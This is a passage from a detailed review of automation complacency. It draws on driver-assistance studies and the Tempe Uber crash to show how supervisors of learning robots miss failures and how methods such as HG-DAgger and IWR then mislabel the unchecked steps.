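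Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this reasoning in 2000. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they write that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone with several tasks cannot watch all of them continuously, and can miss a short malfunction even with the best schedule of glances. A miss therefore proves complacency only if the person checked less often than was optimal. To show that, a researcher has to work out the optimal rate and measure where people looked.

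Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares how people divided their attention with the best way to divide it. They modelled a flight simulation with one automated task, assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and calculated which had the lowest. In their model the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than others, which seems to support the charge of complacency. But their strategy became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring.

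Their result doesn't rule out that reliability affects the optimal amount of checking, which depends on the effort of a glance and the harm from a miss. Gegoff and colleagues describe models of supervision in which where people look depends on the expected value of the information and the effort of getting it. Some theorists infer that it is adaptive to check a machine less when it has a good record, because the time saved outweighs the harm of occasionally accepting an error uncritically.

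The objection is sound when the question is blame, but it doesn't fix the training data, because a missed failure gets the same label whether the supervisor had good reasons for missing it or was negligent.

### A sensible supervisor and a misleading log

Suppose that checking a segment takes the packing supervisor 1 unit of effort, and that a missed failure causes a loss equivalent to 50 units, from the broken goods and the repacking. Suppose also that a check always reveals a failure in time to prevent the damage, and that she never notices a failure without checking. If *p* is the chance that a segment contains a failure, skipping the check causes an average loss of 50 × *p* units. Checking is worthwhile only when 50 × *p* is greater than 1, which means *p* is above 2%.

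The table applies this to 1,000 segments at three stages of the robot's improvement.

| Chance of failure per segment | Cost of checking every segment | Average cost of checking none | Cheaper choice | Failures that get an approval label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 1,500 | check all | 0 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | check none | 10 |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 100 | check none | 2 |

At a 1% failure rate, a sensible supervisor skips the checks and saves 500 units. She is not complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because she checks as often as she should. But if the learning method treats silence as approval, it labels all 1,000 segments as approved, including the 10 failures, even though she judged none of them.

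When the robot's failure rate fell from 3% to 1%, its failures fell from 30 to 10, but the number labeled as approved rose from 0 to 10. That number falls again when the failure rate reaches 0.2%, so the log has the most wrongly approved failures just after the robot becomes reliable enough to leave alone. A supervisor who starts with no opinion of the robot reaches that point early. By the rule of succession, her estimate of the failure rate drops below 2% after 49 segments without a failure, which takes only a few minutes if each segment lasts a few seconds.

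A real supervisor would be more selective. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 segments involve glass and each has a 5% chance of failure, with five more failures expected among the other 900. She would check only the glass segments, at an average cost of 350 units, and catch half of the failures. If she didn't intervene while the robot handled a bottle, that would be evidence that it had succeeded. The same would not be true of a mug, because she wasn't checking. The log labels both segments "robot" and doesn't record which ones she checked.

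The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The 50 units cover the damage in the warehouse but not the harm a wrong label does to the next policy. Checking at a 1% failure chance would be worthwhile only if a missed failure did more than 100 units of harm, so the wrong label would have to do more harm than the broken goods. The supervisor cannot know whether it does, and she makes the effort of checking while the engineers get the benefit. A supervisor who does her job well can therefore be attentive enough for packing boxes but not for labelling the data.

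## What happens when drivers supervise driver-assistance systems?

Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches of road, but the driver must watch and take over when the car makes a mistake. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). The driver's job is much like the packing supervisor's. Control is human-gated, most of the trip needs no intervention, and the car may fail without warning.

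Driving with driver assistance is the best-studied case of a person supervising a capable but fallible robot, largely because ordinary people do it every day. Researchers can put cameras in people's cars and record for weeks where they look. The same people also drive by hand, so researchers can compare their attention with and without the automation, which is difficult in a warehouse. Serious crashes also lead to public investigations, some of them by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US government agency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, the NTSB noted that it had already blamed inattention and over-reliance on automation, among other causes, for crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

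### Where drivers look

In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, ten people commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week, using Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, as much as they felt comfortable with. When it was on, they made longer single glances and went longer with their eyes off the road. Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, cite another study in which people looked at the road 76% of the time when they drove by hand and 64% when the car drove.

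*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* is based on 290 occasions on which highway drivers switched Autopilot off when there was no emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers most often looked away from the road at things unrelated to driving, low down or near the centre screen. These glances were also the longest, and 22% of them lasted more than two seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels nearly 60 metres in that time. Drivers' glances at the road were about as long as with Autopilot off. The data come from around the times drivers chose to take control, so they may not represent the dullest parts of a trip.

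Drivers' attention can drop suddenly. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, researchers followed 16 Tesla owners on open highways. The owners looked down and at the centre screen more, and held the wheel less, from immediately after they switched Autopilot on until just before they switched it off. Mackworth's clock-watchers took up to half an hour to show most of their decline, so time on watch cannot explain a change this sudden. Perhaps the owners had already learned on earlier trips how little attention they could give the road without consequences.

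Time on watch also seems to matter, at least in simulators. In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) had 28 people drive a simulated car by hand and monitor an automated one, for an hour each. Brain activity associated with fatigue and fading vigilance increased during both drives, as did the time people spent with their eyes closed, and both measures were higher when the car drove itself. Scanlon and colleagues also describe an experiment by Greenlee's group in which people looked for hazards for 40 minutes. Detections declined whether or not the car was automated, but only people in the automated car became less sensitive and raised more false alarms. Most of the curve studies found no such loss of sensitivity, although lapses may account for part of the difference.

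Drivers who look away from the road may be attending to something else rather than letting their minds go blank. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people take two ten-minute simulated drives, one of them automated, past billboards showing well-known logos, and then gave them a surprise memory test. People were more likely to look at the logos during the automated drive, and they recognised more of them afterwards.

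### Four weeks with an automated car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how drivers change as they get used to driver-assistance systems. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each. Drivers could use Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, whenever they liked. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the drivers fall into three groups by software version.

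Analysts coded the video for tasks that take both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone. The table gives the share of highway time drivers spent on them.

| Drivers | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 before both updates | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
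| 10 between the updates | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| 9 after both updates | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The first two groups started out more careful with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the second fortnight they were more than three times as distracted as they had been at the start. This looks like complacency developing within a month. The evidence is thin, though, because each of those later figures comes from an hour or less of driving by ten people (last column). The third group provides much more data, but its distraction hardly rose because it was so high from the start. These drivers spent more time on highways, and their trainers had emphasised the benefits of the automation. Either could explain their distraction just as well as the software could.

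In the second two weeks, all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, though, the first group's distraction rates work out at about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% by hand, and the second group's at 11% and 12%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) gives the impression that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist throughout.

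According to a later correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the 2024 paper, however, 17 is the ratio between the odds with Pilot Assist and the odds when driving by hand, both in the second fortnight. Compared with the same drivers' first fortnight of Pilot Assist, the odds rose about tenfold (plausible range 3 to 33). They had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time at first and 6.2% later. The second group almost never took both hands off the wheel.

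Adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, had weaker effects. In both halves of the month, the first group was less distracted when using it than when driving by hand. Having to steer may keep drivers involved, although they also chose when to switch the system on.

Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's more advanced system for years before he drove into oncoming traffic in 2026. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reports that he had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on. He said afterwards that at 20 miles per hour with the automation running he had "zero worries". One crash proves little about drivers in general, but this one shows that a habit of relying on automation can cause harm even when the automation is off.

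### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

Drivers who supervise a driver-assistance system can crash even while watching the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), who all worked for Volvo, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers for *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. In two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object while looking at it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those two experiments and analyses the drivers' reactions. Each participant spent half an hour in a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 kilometres per hour, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated a very reliable automated system. Before the drive, the researchers told participants that the system had limits, gave examples such as objects in the lane, and asked them to intervene whenever necessary.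 During the drive, participants received a reminder if they looked away for too long or too often.

At the end of the half hour, the car came over a crest. Either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car lay in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front soon hid it again, then swerved and revealed it about 3 seconds before impact. The automated car did not brake or give a warning. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road for the final two seconds, yet a third of those who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, and about half never steered.

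Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the object, despite what the researchers had told them. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation, 21 crashed, while none of the 30 with middling or low trust did. Drivers with high trust also began to steer later, typically 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust. Drivers gave these answers after the event, so a crash may have affected their memory of what they had expected. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of a cause.

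Drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30 compared with 13 of 46), which weakens the objection that a driver could reasonably have judged the bag harmless. The artificial setting is a more serious objection. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, there was no other traffic, and some may have felt sure that nobody would let them get hurt.

In signal-detection terms, these drivers seem to have adopted a stricter response criterion. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake let an obstacle grow larger in their view before they react. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, gives this some support. People mostly looked at a hazardous pedestrian about as early with automation as without, but they made their first manoeuvre later.

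About 70% of the drivers who crashed on the test track had paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Trust in the system may have first made them check the road less and then delayed their response once the danger was in front of them.

A packing supervisor could make the same mistake. If the robot usually recovers on its next attempt after fumbling a mug, she has good reason to wait, even on the occasion when it doesn't recover. She stays silent then because she expects the robot to correct itself, not because she approves of the fumble or overlooked it. An eye tracker would show that she was watching, but not why she stayed silent.

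### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo running driving software that Uber was still developing. The woman in the driver's seat was an Uber employee whose job was to watch the software and take over when it failed. Of the cases official investigators have examined, this is perhaps the closest to a worker supervising a learning robot.

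The operator had completed a three-week course and further classes, and had supervised the car on this route 73 times. Uber had given her a performance reward for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017. Operators' training covered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, as the victim was doing. The company's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times.

The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.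 Uber had also turned off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

The operator was looking at her phone. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down for almost a third of the trip, and records from a video service showed that she was streaming a television show throughout. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, looked up 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

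She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this. As in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a person's own account was a poor guide to whether she had been paying attention.

The NTSB found that fatigue did not cause the crash. Vigilance decrement is not a good explanation either, because the video had been playing since the start of the trip and the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes. The board called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her case meets Moray and Inagaki's proposed standard better than most laboratory misses do, because the camera recorded where she looked and she was clearly checking too little. But nobody knows whether she would also have watched a show while driving an ordinary car.

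The board faulted Uber as well as the operator, finding that the company had failed to recognise the risk of complacency and to take effective measures against it. Uber had cameras in every car that could have exposed the problem, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also gone from two test drivers per car to one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Streetsblog. Uber's own accident record gave little cause for alarm, since another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that happened while its cars were driving themselves.

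On an earlier pass along the same section of road that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. There was no incident, so nothing prompted anyone to review the video. A method that treats a lack of intervention as approval would have counted those seconds as good driving that she had watched.

### Warnings that tell drivers to pay attention

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring and warning them. Most early systems measured torque (turning force) on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was holding it. Others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. If the driver does not respond, the warnings usually become louder or more prominent, and some cars eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automation.

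Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how 14 people new to partial automation adapted to it during a month with a Tesla Model 3. The car had a camera facing the driver, but at the time Autopilot monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque. Its warnings began with a grey icon and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it added a tone, then two tones, and finally slowed the car and made the automation unavailable for the rest of the trip. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings.

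The warnings changed how people drove. Between the first week and the fourth, warnings that went beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Lockouts fell from nine to one, though a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in the whole study. But first-stage warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated, and how little they had to do to stop them.

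In video recorded around the warnings, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points by the fourth week, and the share they spent looking away from the road and the car's display rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off sooner once a warning ended. Most stopped the warnings by nudging the wheel, and in about 3% of cases they used a knee or another part of the body. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, said that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

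Torque is also a poor measure because the system can warn drivers who are holding the wheel. In about half of the first-stage cases where the video showed the driver's hands, she had at least one hand on the wheel when the warning began. A driver who was watching the road and lightly holding the wheel got the same message as one who was reading her phone.

It is hard to say whether the warnings made driving safer overall, because Mueller and colleagues analysed behaviour only around the warnings and had no comparison group driving without them. A driver who looks away more often but more briefly may be safer than one who looks away for half a minute. But short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little to make driving safer.

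The test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues had better monitoring, where a researcher in the back seat watched the drivers' eyes and triggered reminders when they looked away. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel made no clear difference, as 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to.

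Holding the wheel may matter more in other emergencies. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which requiring drivers to hold the wheel after they ignored visual reminders made them better at catching a car that drifted out of its lane. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way, but she can't feel that the car has failed to detect a garbage bag.

Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites research in which Autopilot users manipulated the wheel to seem attentive or slept while the car drove. Rules have also often focused on drivers' hands. European regulations adopted in 2017 required a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and an audible one after 30, while most American states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving.

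Better automation has not removed the problem. In the 2026 Carscoops article, Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests new cars, praised Tesla's progress but warned that the system will get something wrong after perhaps 500 or 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 30 miles a day would go two to five weeks before that mistake and would still have to be ready for it.

### From the road to the warehouse

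Drivers tend to look away from the road when driver assistance is working well. This happens with both new users and owners, on roads and in simulators, and people who supervise robots should behave similarly. They should also tend to learn the rules of a monitoring system instead of its purpose. If a warehouse requires a supervisor to press a button every minute to prove that she is watching, it should expect her to learn to press the button whether or not she is watching.

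The crash rates should not carry over to packing work, because they depend on speed. Drivers on the test track had about three seconds after the obstacle reappeared, so a one-second delay could cause a collision. A packing supervisor who reacts a second late can still straighten a bent carton flap, though she may have less time than the drivers did to catch a slipping bottle.

Personal danger makes it harder to compare drivers with remote robot supervisors. Drivers risk their own lives and still look at their phones, so remote supervisors, who risk only broken goods, might do worse. But drivers have their phones within reach and nobody to object, whereas an employer can forbid phones and check the video. Uber's example suggests that a company may not do this even when it can.

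Private drivers also tend to supervise automation for shorter periods than packing supervisors do. Drivers in the Volvo study chose when to turn the automation on, and the recorded highway part of an average trip lasted only 13 minutes. The first group used Pilot Assist for less than three of its 36 hours on the highway. A packing supervisor cannot switch the robot off when she feels tired, and her shift may last eight hours. Vigilance decrement may play only a small part in short private trips, but it is likely to matter more in her work. For the same reason, the Tempe operator is a better guide to paid supervision than the private drivers are, although she is only one person.

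Failures are also much more frequent in the warehouse for now. A supervisor whose robot needs help a few times an hour regularly sees that it can fail, while the test-track drivers saw half an hour of flawless driving. As retraining makes the robot more reliable, the supervisor's situation will become more like the drivers'.

Drivers also take over when the automation has not failed. Nordhoff interviewed 103 Tesla users, mostly men recruited from online communities, about why they switched the automation off. They often did so because they expected it to fail, but some took over because a passenger was uncomfortable, because they enjoyed driving, or for no reason they could name. A robot's supervisor might similarly take the controls to speed up a slow grasp that would have succeeded, and the log would show an intervention without a failure.

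## Do people who supervise learning robots lapse in the same way?

They probably do, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. Robot learning researchers have mostly asked when people take over. To find lapses, they would also have to record the failures that people let pass, which they have rarely done.

### When people take over

For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) collected a detailed record of takeovers before designing a learning method that rewards a robot for following corrections. Eight people who knew how to operate robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. Participants watched two camera views and took the controls when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

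To find out what prompted the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate policy to do each task well and used it to score every moment of the recordings. The score rises as the robot gets closer to finishing. Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions at takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, which suggests that people weren't reacting to single bad actions. For every participant and every task, takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the score had stopped rising or had dropped.

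The resulting model of a supervisor is simple:

chance of a takeover = *α* if (score now − score *k* steps ago) < *δ*, and *β* otherwise.

Here *k* is how far back the supervisor looks, *δ* is the least progress that satisfies her, and *α* and *β* are chosen based on how often people actually intervened. The researchers tested the model on human data they had set aside.

| Model of the supervisor | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers that the model predicted |
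|---|---|---|
| Reacts to lack of progress | 18% | 61% |
| Reacts to a poor single action | 11% | 45% |
| Takes over at random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

Lack of progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four-fifths of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. In those cases the supervisor may have been patient or inattentive, or the score may have been wrong. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because nobody judged which stalls needed a takeover. The protocol may also have affected the result, since insufficient progress was one of its criteria for taking over.

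This model adds the recent past to Kelly and colleagues' formula, but still leaves out how long the supervisor has been on shift and how much they trust the robot. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the supervisor takes over once recent errors add up to a threshold.

Takeovers were also an imperfect guide to good behaviour. The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and about 30% of the correction segments left the robot further from finishing. Some of the mismatch probably arose because people did the task their own way, such as by grasping an object from the other side.

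### A smooth failure may go unnoticed

If stalls prompt people to take over, they may take over less often when a robot moves steadily towards a bad result. For example, a packing robot that packs the wrong mug without hesitating doesn't look as if it needs help. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test this inference.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels, using a screen with a map and camera feeds. The robot got stuck in three of the four missions. In the other it kept moving, but at a junction it went back along a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this.

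The comparison is weaker than it looks because each mission ended as soon as the participant intervened. The wrong turn came near the end, so anyone who had already stepped in never saw it. A fair test would show people, equally often and at similar times, obvious stalls and mistakes the robot makes while moving smoothly, and count how many of each they caught.

### Expertise, competence and readable motion

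The same tunnel study compared 11 novices, 11 people with some experience of robotics and 5 experienced operators. Everyone watched identical recordings up to the moment they intervened, so differences in timing came from the people. Novices stepped in earliest, usually when they saw the robot stop or approach an obstacle. More experienced people waited longer because they knew the robot sometimes freed itself. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds before acting.

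Waiting helped the mission. When novices intervened, the robot covered no more ground than it did with no help, while more experienced people improved on that. Novices were still about as confident as the experienced operators, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 compared with 6.8. But if an expert gives a stuck robot 20 seconds to recover, a method that treats silence as approval may count those 20 seconds as approved behavior.

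Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, studied how the robot affects its supervisor. Sixty people stood beside a robot arm while it placed 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm to correct it. The robot was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, although it was not.

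Wang and colleagues reported that people corrected the better robot about a second earlier than the worse one when its motion was easy to follow. People missed 2.8% of the better robot's failures, against 11.3% of the worse robot's, but they also made more needless corrections to the better robot. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and therefore correct it later and miss more of its failures. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

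However, the missed-correction rates do not match the paper's counts. The worse robot was set to fail 1,440 times and succeed 480 times across its 30 supervisors. At the reported rates, people would have corrected it about 1,290 times, but the paper reports 1,411 corrections. Swapping the two robots' missed-correction rates gives about 1,409. If the labels were switched, people missed more failures by the better robot, as complacency research would predict. Only the raw data could settle this, so the study is poor evidence about which robot's failures people miss more often.

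Wang and colleagues also varied legibility, or how early a movement reveals its target, but it made no significant difference to how many failures people missed. Other cues may work better. In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) gave an industrial arm a display of eyes that looked towards its next target. People predicted the target sooner when the eyes were reliable, but responded more slowly for a while after the eyes had misled them.

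### A robot that keeps changing

The driver-assistance systems in the road studies mostly behaved the same way from one trip to the next. A learning robot changes with each update, so its supervisor's expectations are usually out of date. If an update improves the robot, she will be warier than necessary, which wastes effort but does little harm to the data. An update that makes the robot worse does more harm, because she may still trust it as much as before.

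Retraining also changes the ways a robot fails, so Smith and colleagues compared the timing of interventions only in their first round of training.

For example, the sensible supervisor described earlier checks only the 100 segments in every 1,000 that involve glass. The robot fails ten times in those 1,000 segments, five of them with glass, and she catches those five. If an update cuts the glass failures to one but introduces three new failures in closing cartons, the robot fails nine times and she catches one failure. Takeovers have fallen by 80%, but failures have fallen by only 10%. An engineer who judged the robot by its takeovers would greatly overestimate the improvement.

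The supervisor could avoid the mistake if she knew which failures to look for. But the engineers may not know either, because nobody has recorded the new failures yet.

The review *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* also warns that people can become complacent with very reliable robots, though it concerns people who share a workspace with the robot. A supervisor at a screen has even less to keep her involved than they do.

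### Several robots, seen from a distance

Remote supervision makes it easy to give one person several robots. Hoque and colleagues tested this arrangement with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots threading a ring over a peg. When participants watched the robots and decided for themselves when to step in (human gating), they had no other task, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. When the robots called for help using Hoque and colleagues' own method, they completed 9.2, even though participants played a card-matching game between calls.

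Hoque and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to monitor three robots at once. But two older methods in which the robot calls for help did no better than human gating, with 5.1 and 3.0 completed tasks, so a robot's requests help only if they come at the right moments. The researchers counted completed tasks and interventions, so the number of failures that participants overlooked is unknown.

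A second task makes even one robot hard to supervise. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot through a map display while also checking the labels on objects it had detected. Participants said they struggled to divide their attention and mainly intervened when the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to areas it had already explored. In ten minutes, the robot explored 569 square metres without alerts and 678 with a trained alert system. Supervisors without alerts presumably noticed some of the robot's difficulties late or not at all.

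Designers often estimate how many robots one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = average time between a robot's needs for attention / average time to deal with each one.

In *FleetScape* (2026), researchers planning a study of drone inspection estimated that one pilot could manage roughly ten drones. Taking manual control of a drone took a pilot about 38 seconds, and replanning its route took about 51 seconds.

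The formula is risky when a supervisor has to notice problems herself, because the failures she misses raise the fan-out. Suppose each packing robot fails four times an hour and a repair takes a minute. The fan-out is 15 robots, which would fill the hour with repairs and leave no time for watching. If she misses half of the failures, the log shows only two repairs per robot each hour, and the fan-out doubles to 30.

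Measures of free time have a similar flaw to Hoque and colleagues' measure of burden, because they also leave out the work of watching. In *Teleoperation system for multiple robots with intuitive hand recognition interface*, 11 operators each directed three robots. They were free for around nine-tenths of the time with autonomous navigation, compared with well under a tenth when they steered by hand. But the researchers counted all the time that an operator was not using the controls as free, including any time spent watching the robots.

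None of these studies compares people who watch a robot on site with people who watch the same robot remotely, so the effect of distance itself is unknown.

### Hit rate over a shift

In Wang and colleagues' study, people missed fewer failures in the second half of the session than in the first. This is the reverse of a vigilance decrement, but the conditions were unlike a long watch. The robot was set to fail in at least a quarter of the trials, and participants believed they would earn more if it succeeded.

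A laboratory experiment without robots suggests that people miss more failures when failures are rare. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who had 16 targets in each block of nearly two minutes improved, and eventually missed about 17%. People who had two targets per block missed 40% at first and as many as 76% by the end. With so few targets the exact figures are unreliable, but the two groups clearly moved in opposite directions. When retraining succeeds, a robot fails less often, so its supervisor's conditions become more like the second group's.

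The evidence from automated systems is mixed. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, people's performance did not measurably decline over time, but brain activity associated with monitoring weakened when they detected the system's errors.

The table shows how far the robot studies are from measuring a supervisor's hit rate over a working day.

| Study | What people supervised | Robot changed during the study? | Missed failures counted? | Early and late compared? |
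|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 3 learning runs each | yes | no | no |
| Wang and colleagues | 64 trials | no | yes | yes |
| Jiang and colleagues, tunnels | 4 recorded missions | no | only in passing | no |
| Jiang and colleagues, alerts | three 10-minute sessions | no | no | no |
| Smith and colleagues | 20 trials in two hours | two fixed versions | no | no |

No published study appears to measure how supervisors' hit rate changes over a shift when the robot learns from their interventions. Such a study would need sessions of several hours, policy updates during those sessions, and someone to review the recordings for failures the supervisor missed.

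Existing training data offer little help in judging how often supervisors lapse. Smith and colleagues note that the interventions usually come from a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves. These operators know the robot well and want the experiment to work, so their hit rates are probably higher than those of someone who watches the same robot for a living.

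## What does a learning method do with a missed intervention?

When a supervisor misses a failure, the effect on the next policy depends on whether the learning method discards the steps where the supervisor did not intervene, imitates them, or treats them as approved.

Suppose the packing robot drags a small box across a wine glass already lying in the carton. The glass cracks, and the supervisor does not react. The drag lasts 20 recorded steps, a little under three seconds. The robot then closes the carton, so the order looks complete. That night the engineers have 10,000 steps to train on: 1,000 from the original demonstrations, 1,000 from when the supervisor was in control, 500 from just before a takeover, and 7,500 ordinary robot steps, including the drag.

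### Training only on takeovers

HG-DAgger (Kelly et al.) discards the robot's own steps, so the 20 steps in which it dragged the box don't enter the training set. The missed intervention adds no false label, but the robot loses a correction. If the supervisor had taken over and spent 30 steps lifting the box clear, the robot would have had 30 examples of what to do when a box catches on a glass. Without those examples, it will probably drag the next box too.

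A miss also affects a safety threshold that Kelly and colleagues derive from the takeovers. The threshold is the average doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers, where doubt is their name for the disagreement among several copies of the policy. A missed failure adds no reading to that average. If the supervisor mostly misses smooth failures, in which the copies agree on the wrong move, the remaining readings will come from situations with high doubt, and the threshold will be too high. A backup controller that relied on it would then step in too late.

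Newer methods of this kind learn more from each takeover. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a screen shows the supervisor where the robot is heading. If she takes over, the learner records a preference for her action over the robot's, both in the current situation and in several predicted future ones. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving model on the second before each takeover as well as on the takeover itself. A program with fixed rules, which does not get tired, makes those takeovers. With a human supervisor, a missed takeover would produce no data under either method. Each miss would also lose more training data than under HG-DAgger, because each takeover supplies more examples.

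Ignoring silence also causes problems. Spencer and colleagues construct a small example in which a policy copies the expert's recoveries perfectly but keeps making the mistake that requires them, because nothing in its training favours avoiding that mistake. They also trained a one-tenth-scale car with HG-DAgger. It learned to avoid collisions but weaved, because most of its examples were sharp recoveries. Its steering scored 0.0217 on their measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0114 for a human driver and 0.0135 for a policy trained with their own method, which uses silence.

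### Copying the silent stretches

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, keep the robot's own steps for a different reason. If the training set contains only takeovers, the new policy may behave very differently from the old one and make a new set of mistakes. Copying some of the old policy's behaviour holds it steady. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), multiplies the weight of each takeover step by

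*α* = (number of other steps) / (number of takeover steps),

so that takeovers and everything else each get half of the total weight. Training then minimises

(policy's action − person's action)² on takeover steps + (policy's action − robot's action)² on the other steps.

In the example, *α* is 9,000 / 1,000 = 9, counting the demonstrations among the other steps. The drag gets about 0.1% of the training weight, and each of its steps trains the policy to repeat it. Since the old policy already dragged the box, the main effect of training on these steps is to preserve the failure.

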